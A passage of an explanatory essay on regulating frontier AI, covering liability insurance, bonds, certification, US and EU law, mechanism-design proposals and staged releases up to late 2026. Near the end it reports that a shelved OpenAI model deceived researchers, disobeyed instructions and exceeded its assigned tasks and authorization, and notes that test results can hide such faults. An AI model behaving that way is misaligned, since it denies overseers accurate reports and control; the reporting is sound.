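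Whether insurance also makes developers careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can verify the three months of tests and repairs, it can reduce the premium by $3.5bn, and the developer will gain as much as the public does. If it cannot, the premium will be the same whatever the developer does, and a fully insured developer will have no financial reason to take care. Shavell points out that an insurer can more easily check whether a power plant has installed a safety device than how well the operators are trained. Similarly, an AI developer's insurer could test a model but would find it harder to tell whether the staff took warnings seriously.

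Weil proposes an insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. This would give insurers a say in deployment, and they would be more cautious than the developer because their own money is at risk.

No insurer now sells nearly enough cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers at most $50m against errors by AI models, which is one ten-thousandth of the harm in the running example. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's registration statement, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity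 or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Harm from AI is hard to insure partly because of its size and partly because many losses could be linked. Insurers can pay for one house fire because most houses don't burn down in the same year. With AI, an error by one provider could injure thousands of customers at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports an executive at the broker Aon as saying that insurers could handle a single $400m loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims. A thousand losses of $400m come to $400bn, close to the disaster in the running example.

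Insurers have also sought to limit their exposure to AI under ordinary business policies. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks, and WR Berkley's wording would have excluded any claim resulting from any use of AI. In 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest of these removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover.

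By the middle of 2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers had applied few of them by then. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that how widely insurers would use them might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to seek coverage elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

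Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Some specialist AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain.

In this market, requiring $500bn of cover would in effect ban any developer that could not self-insure, however safe its model. Requiring $50m would be feasible and would make an outside insurer examine the model. But a fair premium for that policy would be only $0.5m in the running example, far too little to change the release decision.

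### Bonds posted before release

Under a bond, which needs no insurer, the developer deposits money before release, loses it if the model causes serious harm, and otherwise gets it back after a fixed period. The closest theoretical treatment is *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), which studies rules that bar anyone without a certain level of assets from a dangerous activity.

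In the running example, a bond of just over $100bn would stop the release. Insurance can weaken a developer's motive to take care when the insurer can't observe its precautions. A bond avoids this problem because the developer's own money is at stake. For this reason, Shavell finds that an asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance in such cases.

An asset requirement also keeps out poor firms, not just dangerous ones. A start-up whose model had a 0.1% chance of causing the $500bn disaster would create $2.5bn of net benefit for society, but it could not deposit $100bn. Shavell shows that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, because setting it slightly below that level admits some worthwhile projects while the firms it lets in still have almost enough at stake to behave well.

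Tying up money is expensive too. If raising $100bn costs the developer 3% a year more than the deposit earns, the bond costs $3bn a year. That would stop a release worth $1bn even if the model were perfectly safe. It would also be difficult to decide how long to hold the money, because investigators might need years to trace a disease to a model.

### The nuclear industry's pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance for American nuclear power with a shared fund and a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site must carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, up to about $158m per reactor. Together the layers provide $15.5bn, or about $16.3bn with a 5% surcharge. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay more.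 After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

Private insurers can cover the first layer cheaply. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No accident has yet used the second layer. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71m, and they had money available for families by the time the governor recommended a partial evacuation. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, while liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8bn.

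The pool improves compensation for victims more than it improves owners' incentives. The owner of a failed reactor pays the same contribution per reactor as every other owner, though it also loses its plant. Suppose five AI developers each pledged $20bn to a similar pool. Victims could collect $100bn, but the developer that released the model in the running example would still lose only $20bn, so it would still release. The other four would each face an expected loss of $0.2bn from a release that earned them nothing. They would have good reason to inspect their rival's model and to want the power to block its release, though competition authorities might object.

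Critics call the limit on nuclear liability a subsidy, while supporters value the certainty and speed of compensation. Weil rejects the scheme for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the owner's liability matters less, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make very capable AI systems safe. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for the US government to back AI companies' liabilities. If the government did this without charging for the risk, victims would be better protected, but developers would have no additional reason to be careful.

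### Protection in return for certification

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, proposed a different bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer met a body's standards, victims could not sue it for harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable if a model escaped its control. California's SB 813 contained a version of this proposal.

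Ball compares AI with other general-purpose services. If someone uses the telephone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. He also thinks competing private bodies would keep up with the technology better than a government agency.

The objection to this bargain is that it removes the threat of liability, and is worth most to the developers that threat would otherwise restrain. In the running example, the cyberattack or engineered disease would probably count as misuse by a customer. Certification would save a developer with $20bn only $0.2bn of expected liability. A developer that could pay for the whole disaster would save $5bn, and would earn $1bn from a release that it would otherwise have withheld.

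Certification would work much like a negligence rule in which a private body defines reasonable care. Developers would have a strong reason to meet the standard and little reason to exceed it. Their level of care would therefore depend heavily on the standard, and bodies that compete for developers' fees may be tempted to set an easy one. Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that body had certified. Officials might hesitate to use a penalty that affected so many firms at once.

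Ball allows for a version that would answer much of the objection, in which protection ends or weakens once property damage passes $500m or deaths pass a set number. A developer would be protected from ordinary misuse claims but would still have to consider the disaster in the running example, up to the limit of what it could pay.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. Victims rely mainly on state law, and Weil regards negligence as the only clearly available basis for a claim. Plaintiffs are already suing developers over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicides and murders. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, largely shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. It may protect AI companies less, because their models help to create the content.

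Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

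The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, relies on safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. It was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, a House Democrat put forward another draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

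The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims bring negligence claims, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

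The revised directive still leaves gaps for frontier models. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't cover business losses. A model that works as designed might not count as defective just because a criminal misuses it. A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers of frontier models will often be able to argue this, because the science of testing for dangerous behaviour is still young.

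## Approval in two stages: what mechanism design recommends

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has hurt someone. A government can also act before then, by taxing a release according to its expected harm or by limiting how many people may use the model. Mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested parties with private information to a chosen outcome, can help compare these options. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes work poorly when a developer is more optimistic than society and the regulator can't tell by how much. They recommend a test on a limited number of users, after which the regulator either approves the model or orders its withdrawal.

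### One developer and 99 households

Their analysis has one developer, N households and two periods, representing the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer can sell its AI model to everybody, to a test group or to nobody. In the second, it sees the test results and either sells the model to everybody or withdraws it, which ends the harm.

Each licence benefits its buyer, who also expects some personal harm, for instance from software that manipulates him. The developer sets the price at the benefit minus this expected harm, so it collects the buyer's whole net benefit. Each licence also does a little harm to the developer and to every household, including those that bought nothing.

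Suppose a licence sells for $10 and is expected to do harm h to the developer and to each of 99 households. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it gains $10 − h per licence and releases the model if h is at most $10. The gain to society is $10 − 100h per licence, because the households are harmed too, so a release is in the public interest only if h is at most 10 cents.

In general, the developer's limit is the price and society's limit is the price divided by N + 1, so the gap grows with the population. With a million households, the developer would still accept $10 of harm per person, while society would accept about a thousandth of a cent. A developer that didn't suffer the harm would release the model however large h was.

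The gap also grows if buyers overlook the harm to themselves. Suppose the $10 consists of a $12 benefit minus $2 of personal harm. Buyers who ignore the harm will pay $12, which raises the developer's limit to $12 and leaves society's at 10 cents.

Guerreiro and colleagues then suppose that the developer expects less harm than society does, and that neither side changes its mind on learning what the other thinks. This disagreement needn't involve any dishonesty. Even winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, disagree about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about them, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown.

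### A tax on actual harm

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. Suppose the government waits to see how much harm the model does, then charges the developer for what the 99 households suffered. The developer then bears all the harm, including its own share. If it also agrees with society about the risk, it faces the same sum as society, $10 − 100h, and makes the same decisions about testing and release, so no approval is needed.

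Now suppose that society expects 20 cents of harm per person and the developer expects 5 cents.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to each person from one licence | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Expected harm to all 100 | $20 | $5 |
| Expected gain from selling the licence at $10 | −$10 | +$5 |

The developer releases the model even though it will have to pay for all the harm, because it expects the harm to be small. Strict liability has the same weakness, since it also charges for harm that has already happened. Quadrupling the tax would roughly offset this developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know that the developer was underestimating the harm by a factor of four.

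Like liability, the tax also loses much of its force against a judgement-proof developer, even one that agrees with society about the risk.

### How large a test society wants

The government could instead charge the developer at the time of sale, based on its own estimate of the harm. Working out the size of test that society would choose helps show where this fails.

If society expects 20 cents of harm, each test user costs it $10 on balance. The test may still be worthwhile because it could show that the model is safer than society feared. Suppose the test is equally likely to show harm of 5 cents or 35 cents. At 5 cents, society would gain $5 per licence from a full release. At 35 cents, society would lose $25 per licence from a full release, so it would withdraw the model and lose nothing more. Being able to decide after the test is therefore worth an average of $2.50 for each licence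 the developer might later sell.

A larger test is more likely to produce the information. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test on m users succeeds with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees success and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional users become less informative. They give the long run a weight of β and the short run 1 − β. The value of the information relative to its cost is then

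Λ = β/(1 − β) × (expected gain per licence from deciding with the information) ÷ (expected loss per test user).

Society should add test users until one more would cost as much as the extra chance of learning something is worth. That gives a test of

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ users if the formula gives a larger number, since testing beyond κ yields no further information.

Suppose the long run has a weight of 80%, α is ½ and κ is 99, so only a test on everybody is certain to produce the information. Then Λ is 4 × $2.50 ÷ $10, or 1, and the best test has 99 × (½)², or about 25, users. This test has a 50% chance of producing the information. If the test fails, society still expects 20 cents of harm and withdraws the model. If a test on 20 users were certain to produce the information, society would test on 20.

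### A tax on expected harm

Society expects each licence to do $19.80 of harm to the 99 households, so the government charges $19.80 per licence. The tax exceeds the $10 price, and an optimistic developer has to pay it too. This kind of tax works well for the final decision about release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that in the second period the regulator can get the right result without knowing the developer's beliefs, by taxing away the whole price of a harmful model and charging nothing for a good one.

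The tax fails in the first period, when the developer also chooses the size of the test. Suppose the developer is certain that the test will measure the harm at 5 cents. It loses $9.85 per test user after tax, nearly the same as society's $10. But it expects to earn $5 per licence later, after a tax based on 5 cents of harm, while society expects an average of only $2.50. The developer's Λ is therefore about 2, and the formula gives a test on all 99 households, which is effectively a full release.

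Raising the tax by about $10 per test user would bring this developer down to 25 users. Under the same tax, a developer that shared society's fears would test on only about six users, with a 25% chance of learning anything. The regulator would therefore have to charge each developer according to its optimism, but if asked, every developer would claim to be as worried as society in order to pay less. The best single rate leaves some tests too large and others too small. This failure is narrower than that of a tax on actual harm, because only the size of the test goes wrong.

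### A limit on users, then approval or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly. In the example, the regulator allows 25 licences in the first period. Every developer in their analysis would like to sell more, so each sells exactly 25, however optimistic it is. After the test, the regulator revises its estimate of the harm. If it now expects at most 10 cents per person, it lifts the limit. Otherwise, it orders the developer to withdraw the model. If it had expected 10 cents or less at the outset, it would have allowed a full release without a test.

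The regulator needs the test results and its own estimate of the harm, but it doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The developer's wealth doesn't matter either, because the rule doesn't rely on a later payment.

A tax can achieve the same result if it changes sharply at the right number of users. In one version that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, a developer that sells to exactly 25 users pays no tax, and one that sells to any other number loses all its revenue and whatever it hoped to gain from the information. In another, the government offers developers a subsidy large enough to make them choose 25. Permits, penalties and rewards all work here by fixing the number of users, so the regulator has to work out the right number itself.

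Financial regulators already use a similar approach, the regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm try a product on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have adopted sandboxes since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. AI developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

### What the result takes for granted

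Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's beliefs and assume that the regulator shares them. But the developer may be right. If the true harm in the example is 5 cents, immediate release would have been best. The two-stage rule still restricts the first period to 25 users, and if the test produces no information, the regulator withdraws a good model. On average, society gets only about 45% of the benefit it could have had. A regulator may also be more cautious than the public, since people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but may never notice a benefit it blocked. Or it may come under the influence of the largest firms, a danger Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge.

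The second stage is useful only if the developer can withdraw the model. For irreversible releases, which would include open weights, Guerreiro and colleagues reduce the policy to a single decision, which is to allow the release if expected harm is below society's limit and forbid it otherwise. They don't consider a mixed approach, in which a developer first offers paid access to a test group and publishes the weights only if the results are good.

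The harm must also show up during the test, and a rare harm may not. If one user in 10,000 would do serious damage with a model, a test on 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of missing it. A developer that chooses its test users carefully is also unlikely to include criminals. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for dangerous uses, but leave it out of their analysis for simplicity. Other harms appear only when a product spreads through society. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) cites the painkiller OxyContin, which passed all its clinical trials and still led to an epidemic.

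In the example, a test on a quarter of the households does a quarter of the harm. But with an engineered disease, a single user could cause the whole $500bn disaster in the running example. Limiting the number of users would reduce that risk in proportion only if every user were equally dangerous, so the choice of test users may matter more than their number.

A limit on users also can't make a reluctant developer release anything. That problem doesn't arise here because the developer collects the whole benefit to buyers. The fully liable developer in the running example collects only a third of the benefit, and an approval rule would not solve the problem in that case.

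An earlier version of the analysis, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), reached a less favourable result. In that version, developers chose how far their models would go beyond existing ones, and more ambitious models were more uncertain. Testing and approval still limited the damage, but developers could build models that were more or less ambitious than society would want. The 2026 version assumes the model is already built, so its claim to reach the best outcome covers only the release decision, not the choice of what to train.

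### Waiting or learning by release

Two other lines of work reach different conclusions about whether a regulator should slow a release, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that might cause a disaster, and assume that people learn about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that this gives society a reason to delay.

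The running example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of disaster is 0.5%, and releasing now would therefore be worth $0.5bn to society. A year of research will show whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.9%, which are equally likely. At 0.1%, release is worth $2.5bn. At 0.9%, it would lose $1.5bn, so society would withhold the model. Waiting is therefore worth half of $2.5bn, or $1.25bn, minus the loss from getting the benefits a year later. If that loss is less than $0.75bn, society should wait, even though an immediate release would be worthwhile on average.

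Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about the harm only by using the technology. Waiting a year would then postpone a year's benefits without improving the 0.5% estimate. Gans finds that this can justify adopting AI faster, as long as society can reverse the decision. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly argued that the only way to deal with the risks is "to ship product and learn".

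Each assumption fits some risks. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how it will affect an election. A sensible regulator would delay release for the first kind of question and allow a limited release for the second. For cases when a regulator doesn't know in advance how quickly a developer will learn, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a result from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that favours sandboxes whose limits on users change over time.

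### When firms know more than the regulator

In the two-stage analysis, the developer and the regulator are both uncertain, the developer hides no facts, and the test gives both new information. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for actual harm works well if they know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks. A regulator could also ask the firms what they know, but Callander and Li show that this becomes less useful as more firms compete.

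In the model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, leads the existing market, but the firm with the best new product will take the whole market. Every firm knows how good each firm's new product would be, while the regulator knows only how likely different levels of quality are. Firms can make recommendations to the regulator but can't prove their claims.

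If the incumbent is the only firm, its advice is reliable because it recommends the new technology only when its new product is better than its old one, which is also when society gains. If it has rivals, it recommends the technology only when its new product is also better than theirs. The rivals are newcomers that earn nothing while the technology is banned, so any newcomer that would win the market recommends approval even if its product is harmful. A regulator that would otherwise prohibit the technology therefore learns nothing useful from the newcomers and follows the incumbent's advice.

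Suppose each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one. The chance that at least one of n products is better is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The incumbent is as likely as any other firm to own the best product, so the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Firms | Chance that the best new product beats the existing one | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
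| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition makes the new technology more valuable but its approval less likely. A regulator in this position would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly. With enough firms, a regulator that isn't too afraid of harm switches to approving the technology by default. It then makes the opposite mistake and lets some harmful products through, because an incumbent that is about to lose the market can no longer convince the regulator of the danger.

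Callander and Li think this helps explain the slow arrival of FM radio in the United States. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told regulators that FM would interfere with AM radio and television, and the restrictions that followed delayed FM by well over a decade.

The result applies to technologies that are hard to reverse and that nobody can try on a small scale. A regulator that can run a good test needn't rely on what firms tell it. For dangers the test would miss, it still has to ask the firms, and their answers are less informative in a crowded AI industry.

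### Paying developers to exceed the standard

A regulator that only sets a minimum safety standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose a contest that rewards developers for doing so. Each developer spends money to make its model safer and submits it to the regulator, which rejects any model below the standard. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random and gives a prize to the developer of the safer model in each pair. The prize could be a tax credit or faster approval. Both models in the pair can go on sale.

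This is an all-pay auction, in which losers don't get their bids back. The bid is the money a developer has spent on safety, which is gone whether it wins or not. If meeting the standard costs p and the prize is worth v to a developer, its best bid is

b = p + vF(v) − ∫F(z)dz, with the integral running from 0 to v.

F(z) is the share of competing developers that value the prize at z or less, so F(v) is the developer's chance of winning. The last two terms give its spending beyond the standard. Suppose meeting the standard costs $100m and developers' values for the prize are spread evenly between zero and $50m. A developer that values the prize at $40m has an 80% chance of winning, which is worth $32m. Subtracting the integral, which is $16m, leaves $16m of extra spending, so the developer spends $116m in total. Under a minimum standard alone, it would spend $100m.

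Developers improve their chance of winning this contest by spending more on safety, unlike in the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams improve their chance by cutting it. In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that the auction increased compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a minimum standard. Participation rises because the chance of a prize makes meeting the standard worthwhile for more developers. But the simulated developers bid according to the theory, so these figures don't show how real companies would respond.

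The design assumes that a single score can measure safety, that more spending always raises the score, and that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. If the score measures safety poorly, developers could spend money on raising it without making their models much safer. Under random pairing, the second-safest model may also be paired against the safest and win nothing, though the regulator could fix this by repeating the draw and dividing the prize.

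A high bid in the auction shows that a developer values the prize, and the score shows how its model did on the test, but neither shows what the developer privately believes about dangers outside the test. If the prize is faster approval, the regulator will also have less time to look for those dangers.

### Licences that pay only for compliant models

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) look for a rule under which developers of unsafe models would choose to stay out of the market. A developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a maximum, based on its model's results on the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover the fee under any licence, while every developer with a compliant model can expect to make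 a profit under at least one.

Suppose a developer pays a $60m fee for a licence that lets it earn the $1bn from the running example only if its model passes a test. If a model that breaks the rules has at most a 6% chance of passing by luck, its developer expects to earn at most $60m before the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A developer whose compliant model has a 50% chance of passing expects $500m.

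Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the rule also forbids every random mixture of forbidden models. More precisely, the forbidden probability distributions of test results must form a credal set, meaning that the set contains its boundary and every mixture of its members.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 70% of those about biology. One model refuses 90% of the hacking requests and 60% of the biology requests, and another refuses 60% and 90%, so both break the rule. A developer that sends each request to one of the two models with equal probability refuses 75% of both kinds and meets the rule without improving either model.

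No menu of licences can exclude the two models and admit the mixture. Under any licence that depends on the result of a single request, the mixture earns the average of what the two models would earn. If neither can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. An honestly built model that refused 75% of each kind of request would produce the same evidence, so the regulator would have to exclude it as well.

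The regulator can accept that loss and forbid all such mixtures, or it can change the rule. Requiring an average refusal rate above 80% would satisfy the condition and exclude both models and their mixture, but it would also admit a model that refused every request about hacking and only 62% of those about biology. For catastrophic risks, a checklist is probably the better rule because one weak point may be enough to cause disaster, even though no menu of licences can enforce a checklist perfectly.

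Singh and colleagues tried the idea on a standard set of bird photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. They set a fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250. A model trained to avoid this shortcut reached the maximum, while an ordinary one that often relied on the background never earned back the fee. In a simulation, a regulator that tested only against three individual forbidden distributions gave a profitable licence to a developer that mixed them. Testing against all their mixtures prevented this.

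These results assume that developers know whether their models comply. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe could undermine the scheme, much as it could undermine a tax on actual harm. It will pay the $60m fee and take the test, and its dangerous model will then have up to a 6% chance of reaching the market. The regulator could reduce this maximum to 0.1% by setting a stricter test and lowering the fee to $1m, but it would then need much more evidence to avoid failing most safe models.

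## Staged release in practice, from GPT-2 to the models of 2026

AI developers began staging their own releases in 2019, well before economists recommended that regulators stage them. How well a staged release protects the public depends on who gets access at each stage, what is measured before the next one, and who has the authority to stop the release from going further. Guerreiro and colleagues would have a regulator decide whether to proceed, but in practice the developer has usually chosen the users, done the measuring and made that decision.

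### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of English in fluent prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published the weights of only the smallest of four versions. It released the others over the next nine months.

| Date | Number of weights in the version released |
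|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. Anyone could download each version on the day it came out, and OpenAI could not recall it. Meanwhile, researchers at four institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied the larger versions.

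In a survey by the Cornell team, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the final doubling in size had added little credibility. But the Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone. Still, by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already public.

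OpenAI could halt its staged release at any step, but it couldn't stop other people from building the same model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI withheld its version for another three months, but this did little to limit access because people could download the copy instead.

Bau (2026), in *darios weird race to the top*, recalls that GPT-2's staged release felt like theatre, because the model turned out to be harmless and OpenAI had nothing at stake. He is right that OpenAI gave up little, since it had no product to sell. But the harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was foolish, and the release gave developers practice in working with outside researchers before more was at stake.

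### Controlling access instead of handing over weights

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers in 2020 and let approved customers use it over the internet. Toby Shevlane named and defended this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model without ever receiving a copy, so the developer can limit what they do with it, watch for misuse and close accounts.

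*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, describes six levels of release, from closed to open. At the first level, only the developer can use the model. The other five are staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and full publication. More open releases let more outsiders examine the model but leave the developer with less control.

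By 2026 developers were also staging the release of individual capabilities. The public could use a new model for most purposes, but only a few selected users could use it for hacking.

### The restricted launches of 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. *ai 172 the first fable* describes it as a model of the same class with strong but controversial safeguards. Anthropic concluded in its test report for the June models that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The US government then briefly restricted both models.

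Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to start small. *ai 162 visions of mythos* points out that Anthropic called the model very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. A company short of computing power would also start with a few customers. The safeguards on Fable 5 are better evidence of concern about misuse, because they annoy paying customers and don't make the model cheaper to run.

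OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "critical" cyber risk, the highest level in its safety policy. Two days later it began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days, which left almost no time to learn from the first group. The restriction on hacking was more substantial, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

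Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. Google's wider release programme did not slow much. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September instead of launching it in October as planned. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done.

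The gap in OpenAI's line-up lasted seven weeks. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the new model critical for cyber risk and high for biology and chemistry. It is also the company's first public model rated high for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring, tightened its filters, and opened the model to subscribers and business customers.

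Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without removing the problem's cause, and he wanted evidence from beyond those tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can behave differently in groups, so tests on one agent may miss how many behave together. Bloomberg's account of the November launch does not mention any outside body that confirmed the fix.

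### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a federal law on frontier AI and listed steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for one. Three of these steps involve withholding something.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release | New frontier models, including some planned launches | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
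| Training delay | The first phase of training for its next frontier model | In January at the earliest, at least six weeks late |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors | After 14 days |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic found its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies only to training, and Amodei gave no end date for the separate hold on release, though some coverage treated the two as one.

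Despite the hold, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Amodei says no security incident prompted the training delay. He calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks of progress in late 2026 would therefore equal about twelve weeks at the 2025 rate.

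Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic is using the delay to move over 100 additional employees to safety projects, and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

The 14-day wait applies staged release to a company's own use of its model. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this but near-future models may be able to. Anthropic's researchers may use a new model for safety work immediately but must wait two weeks before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and asks Congress to require one of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could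 extend.

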